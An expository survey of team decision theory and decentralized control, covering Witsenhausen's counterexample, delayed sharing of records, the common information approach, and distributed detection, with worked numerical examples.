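In practice, each manager could use both today's local conditions and the old report. The expected cost would then be 1 − e^(−2τ/T)/3, which is below 1 however old the report is. At the age where either kind of information alone gives a cost of 1, having both gives 0.75. Moeller and Krishnamachari exclude this combination because they compare *synchronized snapshots*, in which every reading has the same age, so a member who looks further away must also use older readings from nearby. Their thresholds are useful for systems that work that way, but they overstate the disadvantage of a wider view for anyone who can also keep fresh local data.

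Within that family of snapshots, they also work out how far a member should look. The best distance balances the proportional gain from a wider view against the proportional loss from its greater age, a condition that goes back to Marschak and Radner. For normally distributed conditions along an infinite line, the best distance in each direction is

(L/2) · log[(L + vT)/(L + 2S)],

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed at which information travels, S is the distance over which conditions remain correlated, and L is the distance over which they matter to the decision. Looking beyond the local reading is worthwhile only if vT is more than 2S. When S is large, the local reading already reveals much of what is happening nearby.

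If the line is a road with L = 2 kilometres, S = 1 and vT = 10, each member should look 1.1 kilometres in each direction. Even if the decision depended on much more distant conditions, the best distance would never exceed 4 kilometres, because reports from further away would make the whole snapshot too old. The best distance also varies with the decision on a fixed network. On a ring of 64 members, increasing L from 0.7 to 2 to 6 steps increased the best distance from one to two to five steps.

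The formula for the road needs much stronger assumptions than the rule about age. The age rule holds without normal distributions, but it requires the best fully informed actions to be linear in the conditions, apart from a constant, and all conditions to lose their predictive value at the same rate. The second requirement can easily fail. For example, the total load on two computer servers may change slowly while the difference between them changes quickly. An old report may then still help in planning total capacity but be useless for deciding which server should take the next job. Both results also assume that the members' actions do not affect future conditions or what anyone sees later, so the team faces a new static problem each time.

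## A controller who can inform the next only by acting

In almost every case so far, a member's action changed the payoff but not what anyone else knew. The exception was the south manager who watched the north factory's chimney, and that team's best rules were easy to find. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that looks nearly as simple, with two members who each make one decision, but nobody has yet found the best rules for the numbers that researchers usually study.

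A quantity starts at x₀, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The members of the team are two controllers. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and chooses a shift u₁, which moves the quantity to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Controller 2 sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and chooses u₂, a guess at x₁. The state of the world is the pair (x₀, v), and the common objective is to minimize the expected value of

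k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

Controller 1 has perfect information but incurs a penalty for acting, while controller 2 has poor information but can act without penalty. If controller 1 could tell controller 2 the value of x₀, the total penalty would be zero, because controller 1 could leave the quantity alone and controller 2 would know exactly where it was. Since the controllers cannot send messages, controller 1 can inform controller 2 only by choosing where to put the quantity.

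The standard case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5.

### The best linear rules

The equations here are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normal. When a single controller remembers everything, the best rule is then linear, because the best forecasts are linear functions of what the controller has observed. According to *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014), this led naturally to the conjecture that linear rules would remain best for several controllers with different information. Radner's theorem supports this conjecture for static teams.

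Suppose controller 1 keeps a fraction t of the starting value, so that x₁ = t·x₀. The shift is −(1 − t)x₀, and it costs 0.04 × 25(1 − t)² = (1 − t)² on average. The variance of x₁ is 25t². Controller 2's best guess is then y multiplied by 25t²/(25t² + 1), and its average squared error is the same fraction. The expected cost is therefore

(1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1).

The cost is 25/26 (about 0.9615) if controller 1 leaves the quantity alone (t = 1) and 1 if it always moves the quantity to zero (t = 0). The lowest cost under a linear rule is 0.96, which controller 1 can reach by keeping either 95.8 or 4.2 per cent of the starting value. More generally, Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove that the lowest linear cost is 1 − k² whenever kσ = 1 and k is below 1/2. Leaving the quantity alone then gives a cost of 1/(1 + k²),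 so the best linear rule reduces the cost by only a fraction k⁴, or 0.16 per cent in the standard case.

### Moving the quantity to one of two values

Witsenhausen's alternative was to move the quantity to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The size of the shift is then the difference between |x₀| and 5, so

E[u₁²] = 25 − 10·E|x₀| + 25.

The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is σ√(2/π), which is 3.989 here. The squared shift therefore averages 10.106, and the first-stage cost is 0.04 × 10.106, or about 0.4042.

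Controller 2 now has to distinguish between only two values. Suppose it guesses +5 when y is positive and −5 when y is negative. The guess is wrong only if the noise moves y more than 5 towards the other value, which happens about three times in ten million. Each mistake gives a squared error of 10² = 100, so the second stage adds less than 0.00003 on average. The best guess, 5·tanh(5y), does slightly better because it moves towards zero when y is too close to zero to indicate the value reliably.

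| What controller 1 does | Cost of the shift | Cost of guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the quantity alone | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Keeps 95.8% of x₀ | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Keeps 4.2% of x₀ | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.9600 |
| Moves it to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves it to +5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |

Moving to about ±4 instead is cheaper again. Zhu and Başar put the lowest cost for two values at about 0.3648.

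The advantage over linear rules can be much larger. With σ = 100 and k = 0.01, the best linear pair has a cost of 0.9999. If controller 1 instead moves the quantity to the nearest multiple of 10, the squared shift averages 100/12, which adds about 0.0008 to the cost. Controller 2 can then round y to the nearest multiple of 10 and will almost always be right, so the total cost is below 0.001. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed that rules of this kind can beat the best linear rules by any factor, for suitable k and σ.

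### Signalling and the loss of convexity

Controller 1 is signalling, which means choosing an action partly to inform a member who will observe its effects. The shift both changes the quantity and encodes it for controller 2. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) calls this combination the dual role of control. Controller 2 needs to know x₁, not x₀. Moving to +5 or −5 discards nearly everything about x₀ except its sign, but it makes x₁ easy to recognize. A linear rule leaves x₁ spread out along the line and can make it easier to guess only by shrinking it towards zero.

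Because controller 1's rule affects what controller 2 sees, the team is dynamic, and checking one rule at a time can be badly misleading. If controller 2 guesses a fixed multiple of y, controller 1's cost is quadratic and its best reply is linear. If controller 1's rule is linear, the variables are jointly normal and controller 2's best reply is linear too. Both of the linear pairs with a cost of 0.96 are therefore person-by-person optimal. Another linear pair, in which controller 1 keeps about 30 per cent of x₀, is also person-by-person optimal, although its cost is 1.18.

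In a static team with this cost, all such pairs would have the same expected cost. The cost k²u₁² + (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² is convex in the two actions, as Radner's theorem requires, but the expected cost is not convex in the two rules. If each controller averages its rules from the two linear pairs with an expected cost of 0.96, the expected cost rises to 2.06, whereas convexity would keep it at or below 0.96. Even if controller 2 then switches to the best reply, the expected cost is 1.11.

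Witsenhausen later found a way to turn many dynamic teams into static ones, and applying it to this problem shows where convexity is lost. The method treats y as pure noise that no action affects, and corrects for this by multiplying the cost by exp(x₁y − x₁²/2). This weight is the likelihood of y when the quantity is at x₁, divided by its likelihood when the quantity is at zero. The permitted rules and their expected costs stay the same, but the weighted cost is no longer convex in the actions. When x₀, y and u₂ are all zero, it is 1.04x₁²exp(−x₁²/2), which rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 0.77 at x₁ = 1.4 and then falls below 0.01 at x₁ = 4.

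Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, use this kind of rewriting to derive optimality conditions for teams with any finite number of controllers and periods. For the counterexample they obtain two linked equations. In one, controller 2 guesses the average value of x₁ given y. The other gives controller 1's choice for each x₀:

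x₁ = x₀ − (1/k²)·E[(x₁ − u₂) + ½v(x₁ − u₂)²].

The first term inside the brackets would be there even if controller 2's guess were fixed. The second appears because changing x₁ also changes what controller 2 sees, and therefore its guess.

Telsang and colleagues also state that these equations have only one solution, but this cannot be true in general, because all three linear pairs above satisfy them in the standard case. Their proof relies on repeated replies bringing different starting rules closer together, as happened with the two shop managers, but that fails here when k is small.

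### The search for better steps

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists and that controller 2 should always guess the average value of x₁ given y, so researchers only have to search for controller 1's rule. The table shows the main results that Mehmetoglu and colleagues list for the standard case, followed by their own. The step counts cover one side of zero, and half a step means that one step straddles zero.

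| Year | Controller 1's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1 step | 0.404253 |
| 1999 | 2 steps | 0.190 |
| 2001 | 2.5 sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| 2001 | 3.5 sloped steps | 0.1673132 |
| 2009 | 3.5 sloped steps | 0.1670790 |
| 2011 | 4 sloped steps | 0.16692462 |
| 2014 | 5 sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

More steps lower the cost because controller 1 does not have to move the quantity so far. If the levels are 6.5 apart, for example, x₀ is never more than 3.25 from the nearest one. The shifts then cost about 0.14, and controller 2's occasional confusion between neighbouring levels adds about 0.03. Closer levels would shorten the shifts, but controller 2 would confuse them more often.

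The steps slope because it is slightly better to move the quantity almost to a level than exactly onto it. Suppose x₀ is a distance e from its level and controller 1 leaves a fraction s of that distance. The shift adds k²(1 − s)²e² to the team's loss. Controller 2 can hardly detect so small a remainder through the noise, so the remainder adds about s²e² to the squared error of the guess. The sum is smallest when s = k²/(1 + k²). In the standard case, this gives a slope of about 0.04 and makes the sum about 4 per cent smaller than if controller 1 moved the quantity exactly onto the level.

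The searches used different methods, including neural networks and techniques from game theory. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) used a technique for designing codes for noisy channels and found four sloped steps without assuming any shape in advance. Mehmetoglu and colleagues started with one straight piece and let it split during the search. Their program first assigned starting values to pieces partly at random, then gradually removed the randomness, which helps to avoid poor local minima. The fifth step they found lowers the cost by less than two millionths of the total. They also report that every step is exactly straight, but they allowed only straight pieces, so this is little evidence that the best rule has straight steps.

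The current record may be lower than 0.16692291. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, Tseng (2019) credits an earlier local search algorithm with the best known results on the counterexample.

None of these searches proves that a lower cost is impossible. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that as finite versions of the problem get finer, the costs of their best rules approach the true minimum. That justifies searching among rules with finitely many levels, but a search can still stop at a local minimum of the finite version. Pulkit Grover, Se Yong Park and Sahai proved lower bounds on the cost that are within a constant factor of what known rules achieve. The last two results in the table agree much more closely, to five decimal places, but their agreement is only evidence from computation.

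### When linear rules are best

Witsenhausen showed that linear rules fail for some values of k and σ. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when they fail. If σ is 1/2 or less, linear rules are best for every positive k. If σ is larger, they are best only when k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. This threshold is about 1.57 when σ = 1 and 1.98 when σ = 5, and it approaches 2 as σ grows. The standard case, with k = 0.2, is far below it. At or above the threshold, the best pair is unique, and controller 1 keeps the fraction α of x₀ that solves k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

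Half of the proof concerns very large values of x₀. Suppose that under the best rule controller 1 kept close to a fixed fraction α of them. Each would then cost about k²(1 − α)x₀². Now choose a large number T, and let controller 1 move every x₀ above T to the single value cT, which controller 2 guesses whenever y is close to it. Nearly all values above T are only just above it, so each now costs about k²(c − 1)²T². This is an improvement if (c − 1)² is less than 1 − α. The change must not confuse controller 2 about other starting values, so readings near cT must be very rare otherwise, which requires c² to be greater than α² + 1/σ². Some c above 1 meets both conditions unless

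√(α² + 1/σ²) ≥ 1 + √(1 − α).

For the standard case with α = 0.958, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 1.20, so the linear rule cannot be best. Setting c = 1.1 would improve on it for a large enough T. To prove the other half, Lu and Li compared every possible distribution of x₁ with a normal one. They found that if α solves the equation above and the same inequality holds, the linear pair is best.

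Below the threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under the best rule keeps moving between two different limits, however large x₀ becomes. No rule with finitely many straight pieces behaves like this, so none of the rules in the table can be exactly optimal. The same is true of any rule built from finitely many pieces using polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Lu and Li's result covers a still wider class of functions, which mathematicians call tame.

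An endless staircase whose steps widen in proportion to their distance from zero would fit the theorem. The staircase shape comes from the numerical searches, and nobody has proved that the best rule has it. Yihong Wu and Sergio Verdú proved that there is always a best rule under which x₁ increases strictly with x₀, so perfectly flat steps are not needed. Rules with finitely many levels can still come as close as one likes to the lowest cost.

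Just below the threshold, the gain from nonlinear rules may be too small to find. Lu and Li searched for improvements on the best linear pair at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found one at 39 of the 106 combinations below the threshold and at none of the 86 above it. For k = 1 and σ = 1, Telsang and colleagues computed rules whose cost matched that of the best linear pair, about 0.4185, to within a ten-millionth, and they concluded that linear rules are optimal there. But Lu and Li's theorem implies that some nonlinear pair does better.

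### Signalling with small shifts

When shifting is heavily penalized, moving every starting value onto a few levels incurs too large a penalty. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, proposed limiting the shift itself to a few fixed values. In the simplest version, controller 1 subtracts a fixed amount a when x₀ is positive and adds it when x₀ is negative. Plotted against x₀, the shifted quantity then consists of pieces with slope 1, rather than the slope-0 pieces of Witsenhausen's rule.

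Zhao and colleagues see the sloped steps from the numerical searches as a mixture of the two designs, with steeper steps when keeping shifts small matters more. The slope k²/(1 + k²) calculated above fits this view, rising from near 0 for small k to near 1 for large k.

They also prove that, as spending on shifts rises from zero, the squared error of the guess at first falls infinitely fast relative to spending, under both their rule and the best linear one. This is a weak test that many rules would pass, because spending is proportional to the square of the shift, while the error falls roughly in proportion to the shift itself. For very small shifts, the reduction in error depends on how closely the shift correlates with x₀. A shift proportional to x₀ therefore reduces the error most, and a shift with only two values achieves √(2/π), about 80 per cent, of that reduction for the same spending.

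In simulations with a starting variance ten times the noise variance, a version with four steps beat the linear rules when the average squared shift was at most 17 per cent of the starting variance. Ordinary steps beat linear rules when the penalty on shifts was small. Zhao and colleagues concluded that linear rules are not best at this ratio for any k. Lu and Li's theorem contradicts this for k above about 1.95, and the 80 per cent figure also suggests that Zhao and colleagues' simplest rule must do worse than a linear one when the average squared shift is small enough.

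### Chains of three or more controllers

In a longer chain, a controller in the middle must use one action both to respond to the previous controller's signal and to signal to the next. In Zhu and Başar's version, controller 1 sees x₀ exactly. Each later controller sees only a noisy reading of where the previous one left the quantity, and does not know what earlier controllers saw. The last controller tries to bring the quantity to zero and can shift it without penalty, so its task amounts to guessing where the quantity is. The other controllers' shifts are penalized.

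Zhu and Başar proved that best rules exist for a chain of any finite length. They then found the lowest cost when every controller except the last must use a linear rule. The quantity stays normally distributed under such rules, so later costs depend only on its variance, and the best response rates can be calculated backwards from the end of the chain.

With three controllers and the standard values of k, σ and the noise at each stage, Zhu and Başar found three local minima. Controller 1 can remove nearly all of the quantity, or controllers 1 and 2 can both leave it nearly alone. Either plan has a cost of 0.958. If controller 1 removes about half of the quantity and controller 2 then subtracts three quarters of the reading, the cost is 0.901. This shared plan has the lowest cost of the linear plans they found only when the starting variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2, and the response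 rates jump at both ends of that range. These figures come from numerical searches, but Zhu and Başar proved that, for a chain of any length, linear signalling becomes worthless as the starting variance grows, because the cost approaches what it would be if every controller except the last did nothing.

Witsenhausen's rule also has a much lower cost with three controllers. If controller 1 moves the quantity to +5 or −5, controller 2 leaves it there and controller 3 guesses which it is, the cost is still about 0.404. The problem is difficult because later controllers do not know everything the earlier ones saw. If they did, the last could work out the quantity exactly, no earlier controller would need to shift it, and the cost would be zero.

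## Controllers who share their records after a delay

Witsenhausen's second controller sees the result of the first controller's action without knowing what the first controller knew. Controllers who send each other their records are better informed, even if the records arrive late. In the standard model, the team is two controllers of one connected system, such as two pumping stations on a canal, and each chooses an action in every period. The state of the world consists of the system's starting condition, the later disturbances and the errors in the instruments. Each controller sees a local reading before acting, and they share every reading and action d periods later. Their common objective is to minimize the expected total cost. A delay of one period leaves the problem about as easy as a static team, but a delay of two can make it much harder.

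### When later members know what earlier ones knew

Ho and Chu explained the difference in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*. They call an information structure *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects what a later member knows, the later member also knows everything the earlier one knew. The effect can be direct or pass through other members. A controller who acts in ten periods counts as ten members, because each decision may rest on different information.

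Suppose three engineers adjust the water level along a canal, one after another. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the deviations from the normal level that their gauges would show if nobody acted. Engineer 1 reads x₁ and changes the level by u₁. Engineer 2 reads y₂ = x₂ + u₁ and changes the level by a further u₂. Engineer 3 reads y₃ = x₃ + u₁ + u₂. Each engineer also knows the earlier readings.

Suppose the engineers have agreed on the rules u₁ = −x₁/2 and u₂ = −y₂. If engineer 1 reads 4, then u₁ is −2. Engineer 2 reads 1, works out from the first reading that u₁ was −2, and concludes that x₂ is 3. Engineer 2 then chooses u₂ = −1. If engineer 3 reads 2, he or she subtracts both earlier actions and finds that x₃ is 5.

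The later engineers can do this subtraction under any rules the team agrees on. Engineer 2 therefore has the same information as someone who sees x₁ and x₂ directly, and engineer 3 has the same information as someone who sees all three levels. No action affects those levels, so the team is equivalent to a static one with the same feasible actions and costs. If the cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of the actions and the uncertain quantities are jointly normal, Radner's theorem gives unique best rules that are linear in x₁, x₂ and x₃. These rules are also linear in the actual readings, because engineer 2 can replace x₂ with y₂ − u₁, where u₁ is a multiple of x₁.

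The conversion to a static team does not depend on the cost function or on normality. The members must follow their rules without randomizing, since engineer 2 could not deduce a random action from the first reading. This restriction does not worsen the team's best expected result, because private randomization never improves it.

A single controller with a perfect memory is a special case, in which each period's decision maker knows everything that the earlier ones knew. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) calls this structure classical. Partial nesting requires less, since an engineer on a side branch, whose gauge the first engineer's action cannot affect, does not need the first engineer's reading. Ho and Chu found that linear rules remain best in a chain of command even when colleagues on the same level do not communicate.

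Sharing records one period late also gives a partially nested structure. Before acting in period t, controller 1 has controller 2's readings up to period t − 1. Controller 2's latest action that could have affected controller 1's reading was in period t − 1, and controller 1 now has everything controller 2 used to choose it. With a delay of two periods, controller 1 sees the effect of that action before receiving the reading that controller 2 based it on. Controller 2 can then signal through its action, and the best rules may be nonlinear.

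The linear solution holds if records travel as fast as the effects of actions. Ho and Chu add a third system that is connected to the first only through the second. An action in the third system takes longer to affect what the first controller sees, so the first and third controllers can share their records two periods late without losing the linear solution.

Two papers published in 1974 solved the problem for a delay of one period with a linear system, quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026) recount in *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams* that later researchers found many of the convenient properties disappear when the delay is two periods. Telsang and colleagues still describe extending the methods of static teams to longer delays as a challenge.

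### What the controllers need to remember

Even when the controllers know a good deal about each other, their records keep growing. A controller that takes one yes-or-no reading per period could have any of 32 records after five periods. If it chooses between two actions based on its record, it has 2³² possible rules, or more than four billion.

A single controller can avoid storing an ever-growing record by keeping only the probabilities of the system's current condition, given everything observed so far. In 1971 Witsenhausen asserted, without proof, that controllers who share their records after d periods can do something similar. Each would replace the shared record with the probabilities of the system's condition d periods ago, given that record, and combine these with its own recent readings and actions.

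Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed in 1978 that the assertion is true for a delay of one period and false for longer delays, as *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) reports.

In the canal example, suppose the shared record pointed to dry weather, so station 1 followed a rule suited to dry weather. A newly shared reading then shows that the weather was wet. The probabilities for that earlier date are now the same as if the record had always pointed to wet weather, in which case station 1 would have followed a different rule. Station 2 therefore cannot tell from these probabilities which rule station 1 was using, and it needs to know the rule to interpret a recent rise in the water level. A one-period delay avoids this problem because station 2 already has a record of every earlier action.

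Kurtaran proposed a different summary for longer delays, but proved only that it was sufficient in the last period. Nayyar and his coauthors consider the argument for earlier periods incomplete. They could neither complete it nor find a counterexample, so they derived their own summaries by a different method.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

The common information approach divides each controller's knowledge into common information, which is the shared record, and private information, which is whatever else that controller knows. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed this approach for a broad class of teams. It covers controllers who share everything at regular intervals, share only their actions, or share their records with different delays. According to the tutorial *Decentralized stochastic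 control* (2013), earlier researchers had used versions of the idea for particular information structures.

We can imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the right action for a controller may depend on its private information, the coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, a function from that controller's private information to an action. The controllers apply their prescriptions mechanically, so the coordinator makes all the decisions.

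The coordinator never forgets anything, because the shared record only grows. The problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision maker controlling a system that is partly hidden. Here the hidden part includes every controller's private information as well as the condition of the system. Let π be the coordinator's belief, meaning the probabilities of all these hidden quantities given the common information and the earlier prescriptions. The coordinator needs no other summary of the past, and can find the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last period:

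V_t(π) = min E[cost in period t + V_{t+1}(π′)].

V_t(π) is the lowest expected cost from period t onwards, and it is zero after the last period. The minimum is over all combinations of prescriptions, and π′ is the belief after new entries reach the shared record.

The team does not need an actual coordinator. Every controller has the common information and knows the method agreed in advance, so each can work out all the prescriptions and apply their own. Conversely, any feasible set of rules becomes a set of prescriptions once the common information is known. The lowest expected cost is therefore the same for the coordinator and the team.

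The coordinator can simplify both controllers' rules together. Checking one rule at a time would not establish that the belief is a sufficient summary, because if controller 2 used every detail of the shared record, controller 1 might need every detail to predict controller 2's action.

### Prescriptions for the two factories

The two factory managers from the opening example can use this method. Each sees only a local cost, which is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Suppose they also share an order book that shows whether the week is ordinary or busy, and that both kinds of week are equally likely whatever the costs. The market pays 10 if only one factory runs. If both run, it pays 10 in an ordinary week and 14 in a busy one.

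The coordinator sees only the order book. Each manager privately knows whether the local cost is low or high, so there are four possible prescriptions for each manager: always run, never run, run only when the cost is low, or run only when the cost is high. That makes 16 pairs of prescriptions for each kind of week. The table gives the expected profit for four of these pairs.

| North's prescription | South's prescription | Ordinary week | Busy week |
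|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | Never run | 6 | 6 |
| Always run | Run at a low cost | 5 | 7 |
| Run at a low cost | Run at a low cost | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Always run | Always run | 2 | 6 |

The best pairs earn 6 in an ordinary week and 7 in a busy one, for an average of 6.5. Without the order book, the managers could earn only 6 on average.

The coordinator has compared 16 + 16 = 32 pairs. A direct search would compare 16 × 16 = 256, because each manager can see four combinations of local cost and order book and so has 16 rules. Nayyar and colleagues use the same counts to introduce their method.

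The approach is more useful when the team acts repeatedly. Suppose every week is ordinary and each factory's cost stays the same for two weeks. After the first week, both managers learn which factories ran, but neither learns the other's cost.

If north always runs and south never does, the firm earns 6 in each week, or 12 in all. Nobody learns anything from the first week's record, because north would have run at either cost. The coordinator can do better by telling both managers to run only at a low cost in the first week. This earns 5.5 that week instead of 6, but the managers can then learn both costs from the record. In the second week, exactly one factory runs, and it is the cheaper one if their costs differ. That earns 7 on average, for a total of 12.5, which is the most any plan can achieve.

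The managers' actions signal their costs, and the coordinator accounts for this through the belief π. An idle factory means a high cost if the manager had instructions to run only at a low cost, but it reveals nothing about the cost if the instructions were never to run. The coordinator therefore chooses prescriptions partly for what their results will add to the common information.

A direct search would have to consider more than a million pairs of two-week plans. The coordinator instead considers 16 pairs for the first week. Each can lead to at most four records, and there are 16 pairs to consider after each record, so the second week takes at most 1,024 comparisons. If the managers also shared their costs after the first week, the firm could earn 6 in the first week and 7 in the second, half a unit more than it can without that information.

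For controllers who share everything after d periods, the method gives two replacements for Witsenhausen's summary. One is the coordinator's belief about the system and everyone's private information, which depends on the rules the controllers have used. The other keeps the probabilities of the system's state d periods ago and adds a description of the rules used since then. Those probabilities do not depend on the rules, because the shared record contains every action up to that date. Nayyar and colleagues show that both results reduce to Witsenhausen's when the delay is one period.

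### Why longer delays are harder

A prescription must give an action for every possible value of a controller's private information, and a longer delay leaves more information private. Suppose each controller gets one yes-or-no reading per period and has two possible actions. With a delay of d periods, each controller has d private readings. These have 2^d possible combinations, so there are 2^(2^d) possible prescriptions. A controller's own recent actions add no cases, because the readings and earlier prescriptions determine them.

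| Delay in periods | Cases to provide for | Prescriptions per controller | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The coordinator may have to compare all these pairs for each belief in each period, and there can be very many beliefs. If the controllers have no common information, the coordinator has nothing to observe and must choose their complete rules at the start, so the approach saves no work.

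*Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi, 2026) avoids the growth in prescriptions by giving each controller a separate calculation. With the other controllers' rules held fixed, each controller chooses among actions, as in an ordinary problem with one decision maker. It keeps a private belief about the system and the other controllers' private information, based on everything it knows, and a second belief based only on the shared record. If it has two possible actions, it compares only those two in each situation, however long the delay.

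Charalambous and his coauthors say this settles a problem open since Witsenhausen's 1971 paper, because their equations have the main properties of dynamic programming for a single controller. But their conditions are necessary and sufficient only for person-by-person optimality. In the two-week factory problem, a plan under which north always runs and south never does would meet such conditions, since neither manager could improve on it alone. That plan earns 12, while the coordinator's plan earns 12.5. A team using the new equations would still need a way to tell which of several person-by-person optimal plans is best.

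### Better linear rules for long delays

When readings and actions can be any numbers, even a delay of one period allows infinitely many prescriptions. With longer delays, engineers often use only linear rules, although nonlinear ones may do better. Aditya Mahajan and Ashutosh Nayyar studied the linear case in *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems* (2014). If the controllers' responses to their private information are fixed, finding the best response to the common information is a standard problem for a single controller. Finding the best responses to private information is harder, because the function to be minimized is generally not convex in them.

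Nguyen and Malikopoulos work on this harder part for linear systems with normally distributed noise, a quadratic cost and a delay of at least two periods. They start with linear rules from a method that Xu, Zhang and Başar published in 2023. Both controllers use the shared record to estimate the system's condition and predict their recent readings. Only one controller has so far seen the difference between each recent reading and its prediction. The algorithm keeps the response to the shared estimate and adjusts how strongly each controller reacts to these differences.

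Nguyen and Malikopoulos derive an exact formula for how the long-run average cost changes with each reaction. The algorithm uses this formula to adjust the reactions in small steps, checking that each step lowers the cost and keeps the system stable. They also show that the direction of each step solves a least-squares problem. For each controller, one calculates the change of action that would have reduced present and future costs, then finds the multiple of the surprises that best predicts this change.

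One test of the algorithm used a system with two linked quantities, each visible to only one controller, and a five-period delay in sharing records. Without control, a disturbance that pushed both quantities in the same direction would grow by 40 per cent per period. The algorithm cut the average cost by 28 per cent from its starting level. Another test used a team of three.

The 28 per cent improvement is measured against one set of starting rules, so it does not show how close the final rules are to the best linear ones. The method stops when no controller can lower the cost by slightly changing their own reactions, so, as Nguyen and Malikopoulos acknowledge, it can miss improvements that require several controllers to change together. It also needs starting rules that already keep the system stable and meet other conditions.

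### Deciding what to share

A team may be able to shorten the delay by choosing to send some records sooner. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that choose messages and control actions together. Some sharing is automatic, and any extra messages add to the team's cost. The system is linear, with normally distributed noise and a quadratic control cost.

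Extra messages can make a team's information no longer partially nested, even if the automatic sharing is partially nested. If the managers in the two-week problem shared nothing, they would form a static team. Once they share a list of which factories ran, north's action affects what south knows, but south still does not know the cost on which north based that action. The list raises the best two-week profit from 12 to 12.5, but it also introduces signalling, which makes the best plan harder to find.

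You and Zhang give two conditions that prevent this in their model. An action that has no effect on the system must not enter anyone's later information, and an action that does affect the system must influence the next reading of at least one other member. If the automatic sharing is partially nested and both conditions hold, any plan of extra messages fixed in advance preserves the nesting, so linear control rules remain best.

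They construct examples in which dropping one of the conditions makes the best control rules nonlinear, and one in which no best plan exists. To see how a best plan could fail to exist, suppose a member's action doesn't affect the system, but its exact value enters the shared record and the team incurs a cost equal to its square. The member could report a private reading by choosing an action equal to a thousandth of it, and the others could recover the reading by multiplying by a thousand. A millionth would convey the same information at a lower cost, and the team could keep reducing the cost this way without reaching a minimum.

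When the conditions hold, You and Zhang use the common information approach to calculate the control rules. They first add to each member's information any earlier actions the member could already deduce. The coordinator's belief is then a normal distribution whose variances and covariances do not depend on the rules, so the coordinator needs to track only its averages. The best response to those averages comes from Riccati equations, which are solved backwards one period at a time and are standard in problems with a single controller.

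This gives the best control rules for one communication plan. The team must still compare plans, adding the cost of the messages to the cost of control. If it can send or withhold a particular message in each of ten periods, there are 1,024 plans fixed in advance. In work by You and Zhang, members can also decide whether to send a message after seeing their latest readings. They derive a smaller calculation for those plans than the general common information approach requires, but not a complete set of Riccati equations.

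## The difficulty of computing the best rules for detectors and helicopters

The controllers' rules were hard to compute because records grew long and actions affected what other controllers knew. But finding the best rules can be hard even when every member acts only once and no action affects what anyone else knows.

Suppose the two members of a team are detectors that must each report whether a signal is present, without communicating. The state of the world consists of whether there is a signal, which has probability 0.5, and the errors in the detectors' readings. Each detector sees one reading, which is right with probability 0.8, independently of the other reading given the truth. The team's objective is to minimize the expected cost, which is 0 if both reports are right, 1 if one is wrong and 20 if both are wrong. Costs of this form come from *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney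 and Sandell, 1981). According to Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, Tenney and Sandell were the first to study this kind of problem.

If one detector always reports yes and the other always reports no, exactly one is wrong whatever the truth is, and the cost is 1.00. The expected cost is higher if each detector reports its reading. Exactly one report is then wrong with probability 0.32 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so the expected cost is 0.32 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.12.

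| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its reading | Follows its reading | 1.12 |
| Always yes | Follows its reading | 2.50 |
| Always yes | Always no | 1.00 |
| Always yes | Always yes | 10.00 |

Following the readings is still person-by-person optimal. If detector 2 follows its reading and detector 1 has read yes, the expected cost is 1.12 if detector 1 reports yes and 3.88 if it reports no. If the team changed one rule at a time, its expected cost would have to rise from 1.12 to 2.50 before falling to 1.00. The best rules also differ between the detectors, although the detectors are identical.

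Conferring would not lower the cost any further, so the detectors' only problem is to choose the right rules. Even when the two readings agree, both are wrong with probability 0.04/0.68, or 1/17. Giving the same report would then cost 20/17 on average, or about 1.18, which is more than the certain cost of 1 from opposite reports.

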